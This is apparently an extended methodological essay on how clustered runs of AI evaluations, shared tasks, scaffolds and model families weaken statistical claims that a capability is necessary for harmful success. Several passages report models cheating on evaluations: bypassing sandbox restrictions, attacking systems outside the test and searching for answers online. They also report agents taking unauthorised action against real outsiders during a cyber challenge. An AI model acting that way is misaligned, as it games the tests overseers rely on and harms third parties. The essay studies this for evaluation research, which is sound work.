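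The failures are just as concentrated. Before Mythos Preview, six models had made 40 attempts between them with the full budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and none had finished. If an evaluator classed all six as lacking some capability, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 7.5% on their success rate. The bound on the exception share would be much weaker. With only six models, it couldn't fall below 39% even if each had unlimited attempts. With the five or ten attempts that each model had, it would be about 52% if q were 20%, and there would be no bound if q were 5%.

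Repeating a run is easier than finding another model. AISI estimates that a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 100 more would cost about $8,500. Those runs would give a much better estimate of how often Opus 4.6 can finish this attack under these conditions, but little evidence about a later model or even a later checkpoint. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, but the newer one completed it in three of ten attempts. Since checkpoints can differ this much, an evaluator should measure the capability again for each one instead of reusing the old label.

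Newer results come from Zero Energy, a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported in December 2026 that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the numbers as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, after an infrastructure problem cut one of its runs short.

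There are more successes here than on "The Last Ones", but they all come from two versions of one developer's model, Astra. The only model that failed was GPT-5.6 Sol. If an evaluator classed it as lacking some capability, G would be 1, and the upper bound on the exception share would be 95% no matter how often it failed.

A model's failures also depend on the test conditions. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup. The per-attempt rate q therefore applies only to the conditions tested, and repeating the test with the same limits can't show what the model would do with more time or computing power.

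### Why one exception is enough

Clustering makes a long series of failures look like stronger support for necessity than it is. A single success still refutes a necessity claim, even when the runs are clustered. If one model that can't write exploits takes over the server on its fortieth attempt, then taking over the server doesn't require that ability, even if the other 159 runs failed.

Exceptions also refute the strict claim even if they all come from one model. Suppose one of the four models in the lower row had succeeded three times at the same task. Those runs would be poor evidence about how common such models are. With an exception in one model out of four, the standard 95% interval for the share of models that can produce an exception within 40 attempts runs from about 1% to 81%. But the strict claim would be false even if the share were only 1%.

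AISI reviewed 122 runs of a single cybersecurity challenge and found that in ten of them an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. This rare behaviour was concentrated in one model. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI's breakdown of the 19 actions, of which 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The 10-in-122 rate would therefore be a poor guide to what another model would do, but one such action was enough to disprove any claim that agents would never attack outsiders during this challenge.

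However, an exception has to be genuine, and repeated exceptions from one model may all result from the same error. Suppose a scoring error has a 2% chance of making a failed run look like a success. If errors occur independently, the chance that three failed runs would all look like successes is 0.02^3, or eight in a million. If the errors all come from one trick that the scorer always counts as a success, the chance is still 2%, so the second and third apparent successes don't help rule out an error.

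Tricks of this kind vary by model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI's tests of five models on tasks that involved finding a hidden string of text. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The GPT-5 models mostly attacked systems outside the test or searched the internet for answers, while the Claude models tended to bypass the restrictions of their test environment. A model that couldn't write exploits but kept finding the answer online could produce many apparent exceptions.

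One decision about scoring can change the results of many runs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks and estimated how long a task it could complete half the time, measured by the time a human would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports an estimate of about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. More runs scored under the same rule would have made either estimate more precise, but they would not have shown which rule was right.

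Mistakes in the test environment can have the same effect. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a misconfigured router in the "Zero Energy" network that let the models disguise their connections as internal traffic and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. If someone had claimed that an attacker must be able to break into those machines to take over this network, the 23 successful runs could have looked like 23 exceptions. But they would all have depended on one faulty router.

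Every run of a model also shares any error in its capability label. If a benchmark wrongly records that a model can't write exploits, each of that model's successes looks like an exception to the claim that exploit-writing is necessary. Running the model another hundred times would produce more of these false exceptions, whereas measuring its exploit-writing again could remove them all.

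## How do shared tasks, scaffolds and model families make runs dependent?

Testing new models avoids the limits of retesting old ones, but the new models usually attempt the same tasks in the same scaffold, and many belong to families the evaluator has already tested. Causing harm without the capability might be impossible on these tasks, in this scaffold or for these families, but possible elsewhere.

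The calculation that gave a bound of 53% for four models also works for tasks, scaffolds and families. If the evaluator picks k of them at random, the upper bound on the share that would allow an exception is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). The table applies this formula to the 160 failures in the invented example, generously assuming that an exception would have appeared wherever one was possible.

| What the runs share | Number tested without the capability | Upper bound on the share that would allow an exception |
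|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 31% |
| Models | 4 | 53% |
| Model families | 2 | 78% |
| Scaffolds | 1 | 95% |

Evaluators rarely choose tasks, models or scaffolds at random, so even these figures may be too optimistic.

### Crossed and nested data

One grouping is nested in another if each of its members belongs to only one member of the other. Models are nested in families, because each model has one family. Two groupings are crossed if every member of one is paired with every member of the other. In the invented example, models and tasks are crossed, because all ten models attempt all eight tasks.

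If each model had its own private set of tasks, runs by unrelated models would have no task in common, and an evaluator could deal with shared tasks by grouping the runs by model. Crossed data don't divide up so neatly. Take any one of the 160 failures and compare it with the other 159:

| What the other run shares with it | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| The model and the task | 4 |
| The model, on a different task | 35 |
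| The task, with a different model | 15 |
| Only the family and the scaffold | 35 |
| Only the scaffold | 70 |

Grouping runs by AI model separates each run from the 15 others on the same task, and grouping by task separates it from the 35 others by the same model. A statistical model with separate terms for AI models and tasks can represent both kinds of link.

Crossing helps when comparing models, because a hard task lowers every model's score and so doesn't favour one over another. But testing more models adds no new tasks, and any peculiarity of the eight tasks affects every model's results.

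*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured correlations between the errors of fifteen small models that made rough numerical estimates, many times per question. After adjusting for the question and the batch of runs, one model's repeated errors were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03). But across questions, the average errors of two different models had a mean correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme questions. Models tended to err in the same direction on the same question, so asking another model the same questions largely reproduced the same mistakes.

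### Tasks with one route to success

A shared task most weakens the evidence that a capability is necessary when the task has only one route to success, like the simulated server that can't be entered without a working exploit. Every model that solves such a task must have the capability that route requires, so the successes are evidence only of how the task was designed.

Suppose that seven of the eight invented tasks are like this, while the eighth server also has a guessable password. The four models without the capability made 20 runs on the eighth task, and an exception could have occurred only in those runs, because the other 140 were certain to fail. Even if we treat the 20 runs as independent, the upper bound on the success rate for a task like the eighth is 14%, compared with the 1.9% that the rule of three gave for all 160.

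Small details of a task can open or close a route. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. In multiple-choice form, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the answer options and asked for free responses, every model failed on ten of the 79, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. A model that doesn't know the answer can still guess from a list or rule out the implausible options. So an evaluator who claimed that success requires knowing the answer could find plenty of exceptions in one format and none in the other. (Some of the difference may come from grading, because a panel of five language models judged the free responses and a program marked the multiple-choice answers.)

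Evaluators like single-route tasks because they are easy to score and explain. These tasks also work well for testing whether a model can do one particular thing, but the same results are poor evidence that nothing else would have worked.

### What one scaffold hides

A scaffold can make a capability look necessary by blocking the alternatives to it. A model that can't write exploits might be able to download a ready-made one, or email an employee and ask for a password, but it can't do either if the scaffold provides neither web access nor email. A scaffold can also make a behavior look necessary by requiring it. If every agent must write a plan before acting, every successful transcript will contain a plan, and planning will look necessary to anyone who records which capabilities each run used.

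The invented evaluation used one scaffold for all 400 runs, so the scaffold's effect is present in every result and no calculation can separate it from the overall average. Estimating how much results vary between scaffolds takes at least two scaffolds. The evaluator can't avoid this requirement by assuming that the scaffold affects all models equally, because some models may depend on a tool the scaffold lacks far more than others do.

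Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, measured how much such settings matter. They gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, each with a published specialist model that the agent could find and operate. They varied how much information the agent received, whether it reasoned in writing, how firmly they prompted it to check its work, how much time it had, and which of three sizes of the Qwen3.5 language model it used. These five settings combine into 432 configurations. They ran each configuration five times on each task, for a total of 8,640 runs.

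On three of the tasks, the specialist outperformed the language model on its own. For these tasks, the table shows the difference in average score between the best and worst level of each setting, divided by the standard deviation between repeated runs of one configuration.

| Setting | DNA classification | Galaxy distances | RNA folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information given | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
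| Size of model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Written reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time limit | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Instruction to check | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

What the agent was told mattered more than which model it ran on. With differences between task averages removed, the ICC across these three tasks was 0.39, so differences between repeats of the same configuration accounted for 61% of the remaining variance in scores. Excluding runs that barely beat a trivial answer or did worse raised the ICC to 0.46. These ICCs aren't comparable with those of Mustahsan and colleagues, because the clusters here are configurations, while each of theirs was one model's attempts at one question.

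The galaxy task shows how withholding a substitute for a capability could mislead an evaluator. Agents had to estimate distances from images by using a specialist model correctly. At the three lower levels of information, 66% to 92% of completed runs failed to do meaningfully better than a trivial answer, depending on the level and the time limit. When the prompt included a full recipe, no completed run failed. The recipe completely replaced the ability to work out the procedure unaided, but an evaluator who had tested only the lower levels might have concluded that success requires that ability. A real user could find a recipe in a paper or get one from a colleague.

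On the remaining task, a set of 152 astronomy questions, the language model answered 97% correctly on its own and the specialist answered 67%. The agents nevertheless used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%. An evaluator who checked the transcripts for use of the specialist would have found almost no correct answers in runs without it. The lower-left cell would have been nearly empty, even though the specialist was unnecessary and lowered accuracy. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that agents may assume a specialist is better, or may explore too little. Models from two other developers also scored about 68% on this task, so something in the shared task or scaffold is a more likely explanation than a quirk of the Qwen models.

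Settings also affected models differently. On all three tasks in the table, information had the biggest effect for the largest Qwen model, while the time limit had the biggest effect for Claude Sonnet 5. The time limit's effect was 1.6 to 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.07 to 0.50 for the Qwen model. A scaffold with a short time limit would therefore handicap Claude Sonnet 5 much more than the Qwen model, and the evaluator might mistake the handicap for a missing capability.

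These results probably understate how much scaffolds matter, because all 432 configurations used the same control loop and tools. When Wiedmann and colleagues added a tool that scored an agent's draft against the correct solution, the share of runs that checked their work against a reference roughly tripled. The strongest instruction to check had raised that share only from 19% to 22%. The results also come from only four scientific tasks, so they provide limited evidence about hacking or biology.

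### How often different models fail together

Models in the same family can fail for the same reason because developers reuse data and models. A company may train several models on much the same data, fine-tune a new model from an older parent, or train a small model on a large one's outputs (distillation). If the parent never learned to look for weak passwords, its descendants may not have either. In the invented example, the failures of the two models in family C could come from a single gap in one training set.

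*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. On another leaderboard with 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. In the larger dataset, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture, with other measured characteristics held equal. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

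Published model lineages don't show every link between models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An evaluator who sorted models by developer would have counted these two as independent.

That study's measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often their failures coincide. That is what matters for harmful tasks, where the evaluator records only success or failure. Chen tested 15 models on a mix of easier benchmarks and found that the correlation in errors averaged 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. On a harder benchmark, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. So models from different developers failed together nearly as much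 as models from the same one. Much of this correlation presumably comes from the questions, since every model answered the same set and some questions are hard for all models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. However, errors can also correlate because forecasters are predicting the same events, not just because they have similar habits. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common.

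Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of similarity between models from the effect of particular questions. For each pair among 38 models, they measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer, beyond what the pair's error rates and the other models' answers would predict. They then used a file-compression program to compare the models' writing on unrelated prompts, since such a program can shrink two texts further together than separately if they share patterns. Pairs whose writing had more in common also shared more failures, after adjustment for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure was modest, at −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), but negative on all ten benchmarks. Even the least similar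 fifth of pairs failed together more than chance would predict, so results from two models that look unrelated are still not fully independent.

An empty cell requires every model without the capability to fail, and pairwise correlations also don't determine how often that happens. Suppose three models each fail on half of all tasks, the failures of any two are uncorrelated, and the tasks come in four equally common kinds. If all three models fail on one kind and a different single model fails on each of the others, all three fail together on 25% of tasks. If instead no model fails on one kind and a different pair fails on each of the others, each model still fails half the time and each pair is still uncorrelated, but all three never fail together. Chen proves the general result for three or more models.

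A simple version of Chen's model explains why joint failures persist as the number of models grows. Suppose that a share h of tasks defeats every model for a common reason, and that each model fails independently with probability a on the rest. The chance that all m models fail on a task is then

h + (1 − h) × a^m

With h = 5% and a = 50%, each model fails on 52.5% of tasks. If their failures were independent, ten models would all fail on about 0.16% of tasks. The formula gives 5.1% for ten models and 5% for a thousand.

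Real data show a similar excess. On a mathematics benchmark, all 67 of Chen's models failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval for the true rate is wide (3.0% to 8.1%). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models acting as judges were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of these joint failures could be mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong. Such mistakes are also a problem for an evaluator, because a broken task defeats every model and fills the lower row with failures.

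### Galton's problem and related species

Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs across many societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of the societies were independent. Two customs might occur together because one depends on the other, or because societies inherited both from a common ancestor or copied both from a neighbour. The same problem arises with language models, which can inherit abilities from a parent model through fine-tuning or copy them from another developer's model through distillation.

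*Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) makes the corresponding argument about species. Its worst case has 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. The groups differ in two traits, such as body size and brain size, but within each group the traits are unrelated. An ordinary regression across all 40 species finds a statistically significant relationship, but it comes entirely from the difference between the groups, and a straight line can always pass through two points. Felsenstein calculated that the data contain closer to three independent points than 40.

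He also ruled out some easy fixes. A rank-based test hardly helped, since its result was still close to significance on the same data. Sampling species at random doesn't help either. If two ancestral species each leave 100 nearly identical descendants, a random 50 of the 200 still represent only two histories. Evaluators face the same problem when they pick models at random from a public repository full of variants of a few parents.

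Felsenstein's solution was to compare close relatives. The difference between two sister species depends only on what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between another pair of sisters. In the invented example, the equivalent would be to find two models from one family, only one of which can write exploits, and check whether only that one takes over servers. The data contain no such pair, because either all the models in a family can write exploits or none can. All the evidence about exploit-writing therefore comes from comparing families A and B with families C and D, which may differ in many other ways.

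Corrections for ancestry can fail too, when a single event changed two traits at once. All mammals that nurse their young have three bones in the middle ear. Biologists could check thousands of species without finding a living exception, but nobody thinks the ear bones are necessary for making milk. Both traits go back to the early history of one group. *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods* (Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell, 2018) describes earlier work by Maddison and FitzJohn, who found that common tests for such yes-or-no traits can produce a significant association from one evolutionary change. Uyeda and colleagues also ran simulations in which two unrelated traits jumped suddenly in one ancestor. Felsenstein's method often showed a relationship between the traits, and more often when the jump was larger.

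A comparable event in AI would be a new training method that improves exploit-writing, long-term planning and persistence together. Every later model from that developer would have all three, while models trained without the method would have none of them. Felsenstein noted that ancestry doesn't matter when traits respond almost at once to current conditions and keep no trace of the past. A capability that a developer can add to or remove from any model with a little training might come close to this, but evaluators would have to demonstrate that.

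### When weaker models lack everything at once

Collecting more independent models solves the problem of dependence, but it may not remove confounding. If the models without the capability are also weaker at everything else, their lower general ability may produce the pattern that the evaluator attributes to the capability.

Suppose 1,000 unrelated models have general ability spread evenly from 0 to 10. A model can take over the server if its ability is at least 7. It passes a test of exploit-writing at 5, long-term planning at 6 and sonnet-writing at 3. The 300 models that take over the server pass all three tests. All 500 models that fail the exploit-writing test also fail to take over the server, and with 500 independent failures the rule of three puts their takeover rate below 0.6%. But no model that fails the planning test or the sonnet test takes over the server either. In a population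 like this one, every skill that is easier than the harmful task looks necessary for it.

The 0.6% bound holds for these 1,000 models and others like them. It does not apply to a model that doesn't fit the pattern, such as one with an ability of 8 whose developer has removed its exploit-writing. Developers who remove a dangerous capability and then cite the necessity claim as a reason to release the model are applying the claim to exactly this kind of model.

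In ordinary regression, leaving out a variable that affects both the condition and the outcome can distort the estimated effect, which statisticians call omitted variable bias. *NCA FAQs*, a guide to Necessary Condition Analysis from Dul's team at Erasmus University Rotterdam, says this bias does not affect a true necessity relationship. If a necessary condition is absent, the outcome cannot occur, whatever the other factors are. The method also analyses each condition separately, so adding a control variable does not change its estimates.

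The reply assumes that exploit-writing is necessary, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. Its logic is sound given that assumption, because if systems without exploit-writing never succeed, sorting systems by general ability can't produce an exception. Suppose that the six invented models with the capability are also the six strongest overall. The runs then sort as follows.

| | Exploit-writing present | Exploit-writing absent |
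|---|---|---|
| **Generally strong models** | 72 successes in 240 runs | No runs |
| **Generally weak models** | No runs | 0 successes in 160 runs |

Nobody has tested a strong model that can't write exploits, so the data can't show whether such a model would succeed. General ability sorts the ten models in exactly the same way as exploit-writing, so it would receive the same estimate. Adding general ability to the analysis wouldn't change the estimate for exploit-writing, but this stability, which Dul's team describes, doesn't help the evaluator choose between the two explanations.

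Erasmus University Rotterdam's guide supports part of this. It says that if somebody can name an omitted variable that explains the relationship better, the theory of necessity is imperfect and needs to change. It also says that researchers can't infer causes from data alone, and that they need a convincing argument for why nothing could substitute for the condition. The 400 runs therefore can't establish necessity without an argument about how attacks work. For the server, that argument looks weak, since an attacker with a stolen password doesn't need an exploit.

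The guide also recommends testing the broader condition when either of two things will do. For example, an apple is necessary for an apple pie, but neither a green apple nor a red one is. The broader condition here would be having some way into the server, which is surely necessary for taking it over, but a model that fails an exploit-writing test may still have a way in.

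## How many independent observations are clustered runs worth?

The 160 failures give an upper bound of 1.9% if every run counts as a separate observation, and 53% if each of the four models counts as one. The right number of observations is usually between four and 160, because attempts by the same model tend to be similar but not identical. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in each household, so they calculate how many independent interviews would have been equally informative.

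### The design effect

Suppose an evaluator has n runs in equal clusters of m, such as m runs by each model. Every run has variance σ², and runs in different clusters are uncorrelated. The ICC, introduced above as the share of variance that lies between clusters, is also the correlation between any two runs in the same cluster (Chatfield and Farewell, 2021, *Understanding between-cluster variation in prevalence*).

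The variance of one cluster's total consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of runs:

mσ² + m(m − 1) × ICC × σ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

Adding up the n/m clusters gives nσ² times the same bracket. The average is the grand total divided by n, so its variance is the total's variance divided by n²:

variance of the average = (σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

If the runs were independent, the variance would be σ²/n, so the bracket is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs whose average would be equally precise.

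The four models without the capability made 40 runs each. With an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the 160 runs are worth about 33 independent ones. Putting 33 into the zero-success formula gives an upper bound of about 9%. With an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 12.7, the runs are worth about 13, and the bound is about 21%.

Extra attempts per model soon add little. However large m becomes, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of clusters divided by the ICC, which is 4 / 0.3 = 13.3 here. Doubling the attempts to 80 per model would raise it only from 12.6 to 13.0.

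The formula also extends to runs that share a task as well as a model. In a balanced design, the design effect is 1 plus the sum of one run's correlations with all the others. Suppose failure in one run has a correlation of 0.5 with failure in each of the 4 other runs by the same model on the same task, 0.1 with each of that model's 35 runs on other tasks, 0.2 with each of the 15 runs by other models on the same task, and zero with the rest. The design effect would be 1 + 2 + 3.5 + 3 = 9.5, so the 160 runs would be worth about 17 independent ones. An evaluator who accounted for shared models but not shared tasks would get about 25.

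All 160 runs use the same scaffold, which adds a correlation between them. A correlation of 0.05 would limit the effective sample size to at most 20, however many runs, models and tasks were included. Nobody could detect this correlation from data with only one scaffold.

### Clustered errors in model evaluation

Language model evaluators have mostly applied this kind of correction to groups of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced clustered standard errors to the field from the social sciences. A standard error is the square root of the variance of an average. Miller's formula starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of scores in the same cluster. The term is positive when both scores fall on the same side of the overall average. The formula doesn't require a separate estimate of the ICC.

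Miller, who works at Anthropic, compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Squaring the ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error gives the design effect.

| Benchmark | What questions in a cluster share | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | The same problem, in different languages | 1.88 | 3.5 |
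| RACE-H | A passage of text | 1.10 | 1.2 |

DROP has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Its design effect is 9.3, so those questions give about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H also groups its questions by passage, but the grouping reduces its effective sample size very little, so an evaluator can't guess the design effect from a test's format.

Each of these ratios describes one model's answers to related questions, so none of them measures how much results would change with a different model, which is the main uncertainty about the lower row of the table.

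Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, apply the same reasoning to agents that attempt each task several times. If there are M tasks and N attempts at each, their formula divides the uncertainty into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks) / M + (average variance within a task) / (M × N)

More attempts reduce only the second part. In their numerical example, an agent attempts each of 20 tasks 20 times, and its chance of success on each task is a random number between 0 and 1. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but grouping them by task gives 7.3, which is 2.9 times as large.

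The design effect gives nearly the same answer. Success chances spread evenly between 0 and 1 imply an ICC of one third, so the design effect is 1 + 19/3 = 7.3, and its square root is 2.7. The 400 attempts are worth about 55 independent ones. Running 100 attempts per task instead of 20 would raise the effective sample size only to 59.

Neither method can give a meaningful error bar for a cell with no successes. All 160 scores are zero, so every deviation in Miller's formula is zero, and so is the clustered standard error. An evaluator who followed the formula would report a success rate of 0% with no uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu warn that an estimated error of zero does not show that the true probability is zero. They encountered this problem on 35 of 507 business tasks, where neither the original nor the fine-tuned version of a model ever succeeded.

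### The population behind each bound

A bound from zero successes avoids that problem, but the evaluator still has to decide what to count. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish an agent's average success on the tasks in a benchmark from its average on the wider population of such tasks. With enough attempts, an evaluator can estimate the first as precisely as they like, but the second remains uncertain even if the first is known exactly. The same distinction applies to models, families and scaffolds, so the same 160 failures give five different bounds, depending on what the evaluator counts.

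| Unit | Number | Upper bound | What the bound describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 160 | 1.9% | Average success rate in further attempts by these four models at these eight tasks |
| Model-task pairs | 32 | 8.9% | Share of new pairs with a success within five attempts |
| Models | 4 | 53% | Share of models without the capability that would succeed within 40 attempts at these tasks |
| Model families | 2 | 78% | Share of families without the capability in which two such models would produce a success |
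| Scaffolds | 1 | 95% | Share of scaffolds in which these four models would produce a success on these tasks |

The first bound is valid for the 32 model-task pairs, provided that repeated attempts are independent once the model and task are fixed. It holds even if some pairs are much easier than others. At a given average success rate, an unbroken series of failures is most likely when every pair has the same rate, so differences between pairs only make the 1.9% more cautious. The bound does not apply to models outside the four.

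The second bound assumes that each pair is an independent draw, as if 32 different models had each attempted a different task. The actual pairs reuse four models and eight tasks, so 8.9% is too low a bound for any population of new models. The lower three rows also assume random selection.

The relevant bound depends on the decision. A company that wants to release one of the four tested models can use that model's own 40 failures, which put its success rate under the same conditions below 7.2%. The company doesn't need a necessity claim, because it has tested the model on the harmful tasks. Necessity claims are useful for models that nobody has tested on those tasks, and for those models the bound is at best the 53% in the third row.

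### Counting the successes again

The effective sample size of the 72 successes shrinks in the same way. All of a model's successes have the same capability label, so the ICC of the label within a model is exactly 1 and doesn't need to be estimated. If the successes are evenly spread across the six models, each model has 12, the design effect is 12, and the 72 successes are worth six independent observations. If models in the same family also always share a label, the successes are worth only two.

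The table repeats Dion's calculation with these smaller numbers, again starting from a 50% probability that the capability is necessary.

| Share of successes that would show the capability anyway | 72 runs | 6 models | 2 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 98% | 80% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 65% | 55% |
| 99% | 67% | 51.5% | 50.5% |

Six models still provide some evidence that exploit-writing matters for taking over servers, but almost none about whether one in a hundred successful takeovers happens without it.

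### An empty cell is not an average

The effective sample size comes from the variance of an average, but the zero-success bound depends on the probability that every run fails. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, describe the common practice of putting an effective sample size into formulas meant for independent observations. They interpret the effective sample size as the one that would give an interval of the same width in large samples. That large-sample interpretation fits poorly with 160 failures from four models.

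A beta-binomial model gives the probability of an empty cell directly. It assumes that each AI model has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution (which covers values between 0 and 1), and that the AI model's runs are independent given that rate. Medical researchers use it to combine studies of rare events. *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches* examines how it performs with very few studies, a situation similar to an evaluation with very few AI models.

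Chatfield and Farewell give the two parameters of the beta distribution in terms of its mean, μ, and the ICC:

α = μ × (1 − ICC) / ICC

β = (1 − μ) × (1 − ICC) / ICC

The probability that one model fails m times in a row is a product of m fractions:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that an attempt fails given that all the earlier ones failed. The fractions rise towards 1 because a model that has already failed many times probably has a low success rate. With four models and 40 attempts each, the evaluator raises the product to the fourth power and solves numerically for the μ that makes the result 5%. For an ICC of 0.3, μ is 10.1%, about half the 21% obtained from the effective sample size.

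| ICC | Effective sample size | Upper bound from effective sample size | Upper bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 33 | 8.8% | 4.7% |
| 0.3 | 13 | 21% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 32% | 17% |
| 1 | 4 | 53% | 53% |

The two methods differ because repeated attempts are better for exposing exceptions than for estimating an average. At an ICC of 0.3, each model's 40 attempts count as about three in the effective sample size. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would fail three attempts in a row about half the time, but 40 in a row only about once in 7,500 tries. If the mean exception rate were 21%, all 160 runs would fail about 0.16% of the time under the beta-binomial model, compared with 5% under the effective sample size calculation.

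The effective sample size doesn't always err on the side of caution. The beta distribution is only one way for success rates to vary between models with an ICC of 0.3. Suppose 53% of the models without the capability succeed on 48% of their attempts, and the rest never succeed. The ICC is still 0.3, but the mean exception rate is 25%, higher than either bound. About 5% of the time, four models chosen at random would all be models that never succeed, and the evaluator would see no successes.

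So the bound depends on how success rates are distributed across models as well as on the ICC. The evaluator has to assume that distribution, because they can't tell from 160 failures whether most models have a small chance of success, or some have a large chance and the rest have none.

### Where the ICC comes from

Both methods need a value for the ICC, and the runs without the capability can't supply one. A standard estimator, used by Nath, Saha and Wang (2022), in *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk*, compares the variation between cluster averages (B) with the variation within clusters (W). For equal clusters, it is

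ICC = (B − W) / [B + (m − 1) × W]

When every run fails, B and W are both zero, and the formula gives 0/0. Switching to another estimator wouldn't solve this, because data with no variation contain no information about where the variation lies.

A simulated dataset from Nath and colleagues shows how misleading a sample with no events can be. It has 20 clusters of 100 observations, an overall event rate of 2.6% (52 events), and an ICC of 0.12. Fifteen of the clusters have no events. Someone who picked four clusters at random would have a 28% chance of getting only empty ones. If they treated those 400 observations as independent, their upper bound on the event rate would be 0.75%, well below the overall rate. With the correct ICC, the 400 observations would be worth about 31, and the bound would rise to about 9%. But they could not estimate the ICC from four clusters with no events.

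Survey research offers little help with this case. Franco and colleagues tested eight kinds of confidence interval on simulated clustered surveys. They excluded every sample with an estimated variance of zero, which would include any sample with no events. In the remaining samples, all the intervals still missed the true proportion too often when the design effect was a simple estimate from the same data. Franco and colleagues attribute most of this problem to uncertainty about the effective sample size.

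The evaluator therefore has to take an ICC from other data. The ICCs of Mustahsan and colleagues measure variation between questions, and those of Wiedmann and colleagues measure variation between configurations. But the evaluator needs to know how much exception rates vary between models that all lack the capability.

Rarity causes a further problem, because ICCs for yes-or-no outcomes tend to shrink as the outcome becomes rarer. In one set of general-practice records that Chatfield and Farewell discuss, the average ICC was 0.080 for outcomes that affected half of patients, 0.032 for those affecting 10%, and 0.008 for those affecting 1%. They also describe a hospital-cleaning trial whose planners assumed an ICC of 0.3 for infections. Infections occurred on only about 0.04% of occupied bed-days before the cleaning programme, and the ICC turned out to be 0.0001.

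Chatfield and Farewell suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a plausible ICC for a rare outcome is no larger than the outcome's overall frequency. If the evaluator followed this rule and set the ICC equal to the mean exception rate, the beta-binomial bound would fall to about 2.7%, not far above the 1.9% for independent runs.

There is good reason not to accept this rule here. GPT-4o's accuracy on the hardest GAIA questions was only 6.6%, so the rule would limit the ICC to about 0.07, but Mustahsan and colleagues measured 0.30. Their estimate comes from only 26 questions and describes clustering by question, but it suggests that agents' successes can be much more concentrated than illnesses and prescriptions usually are.

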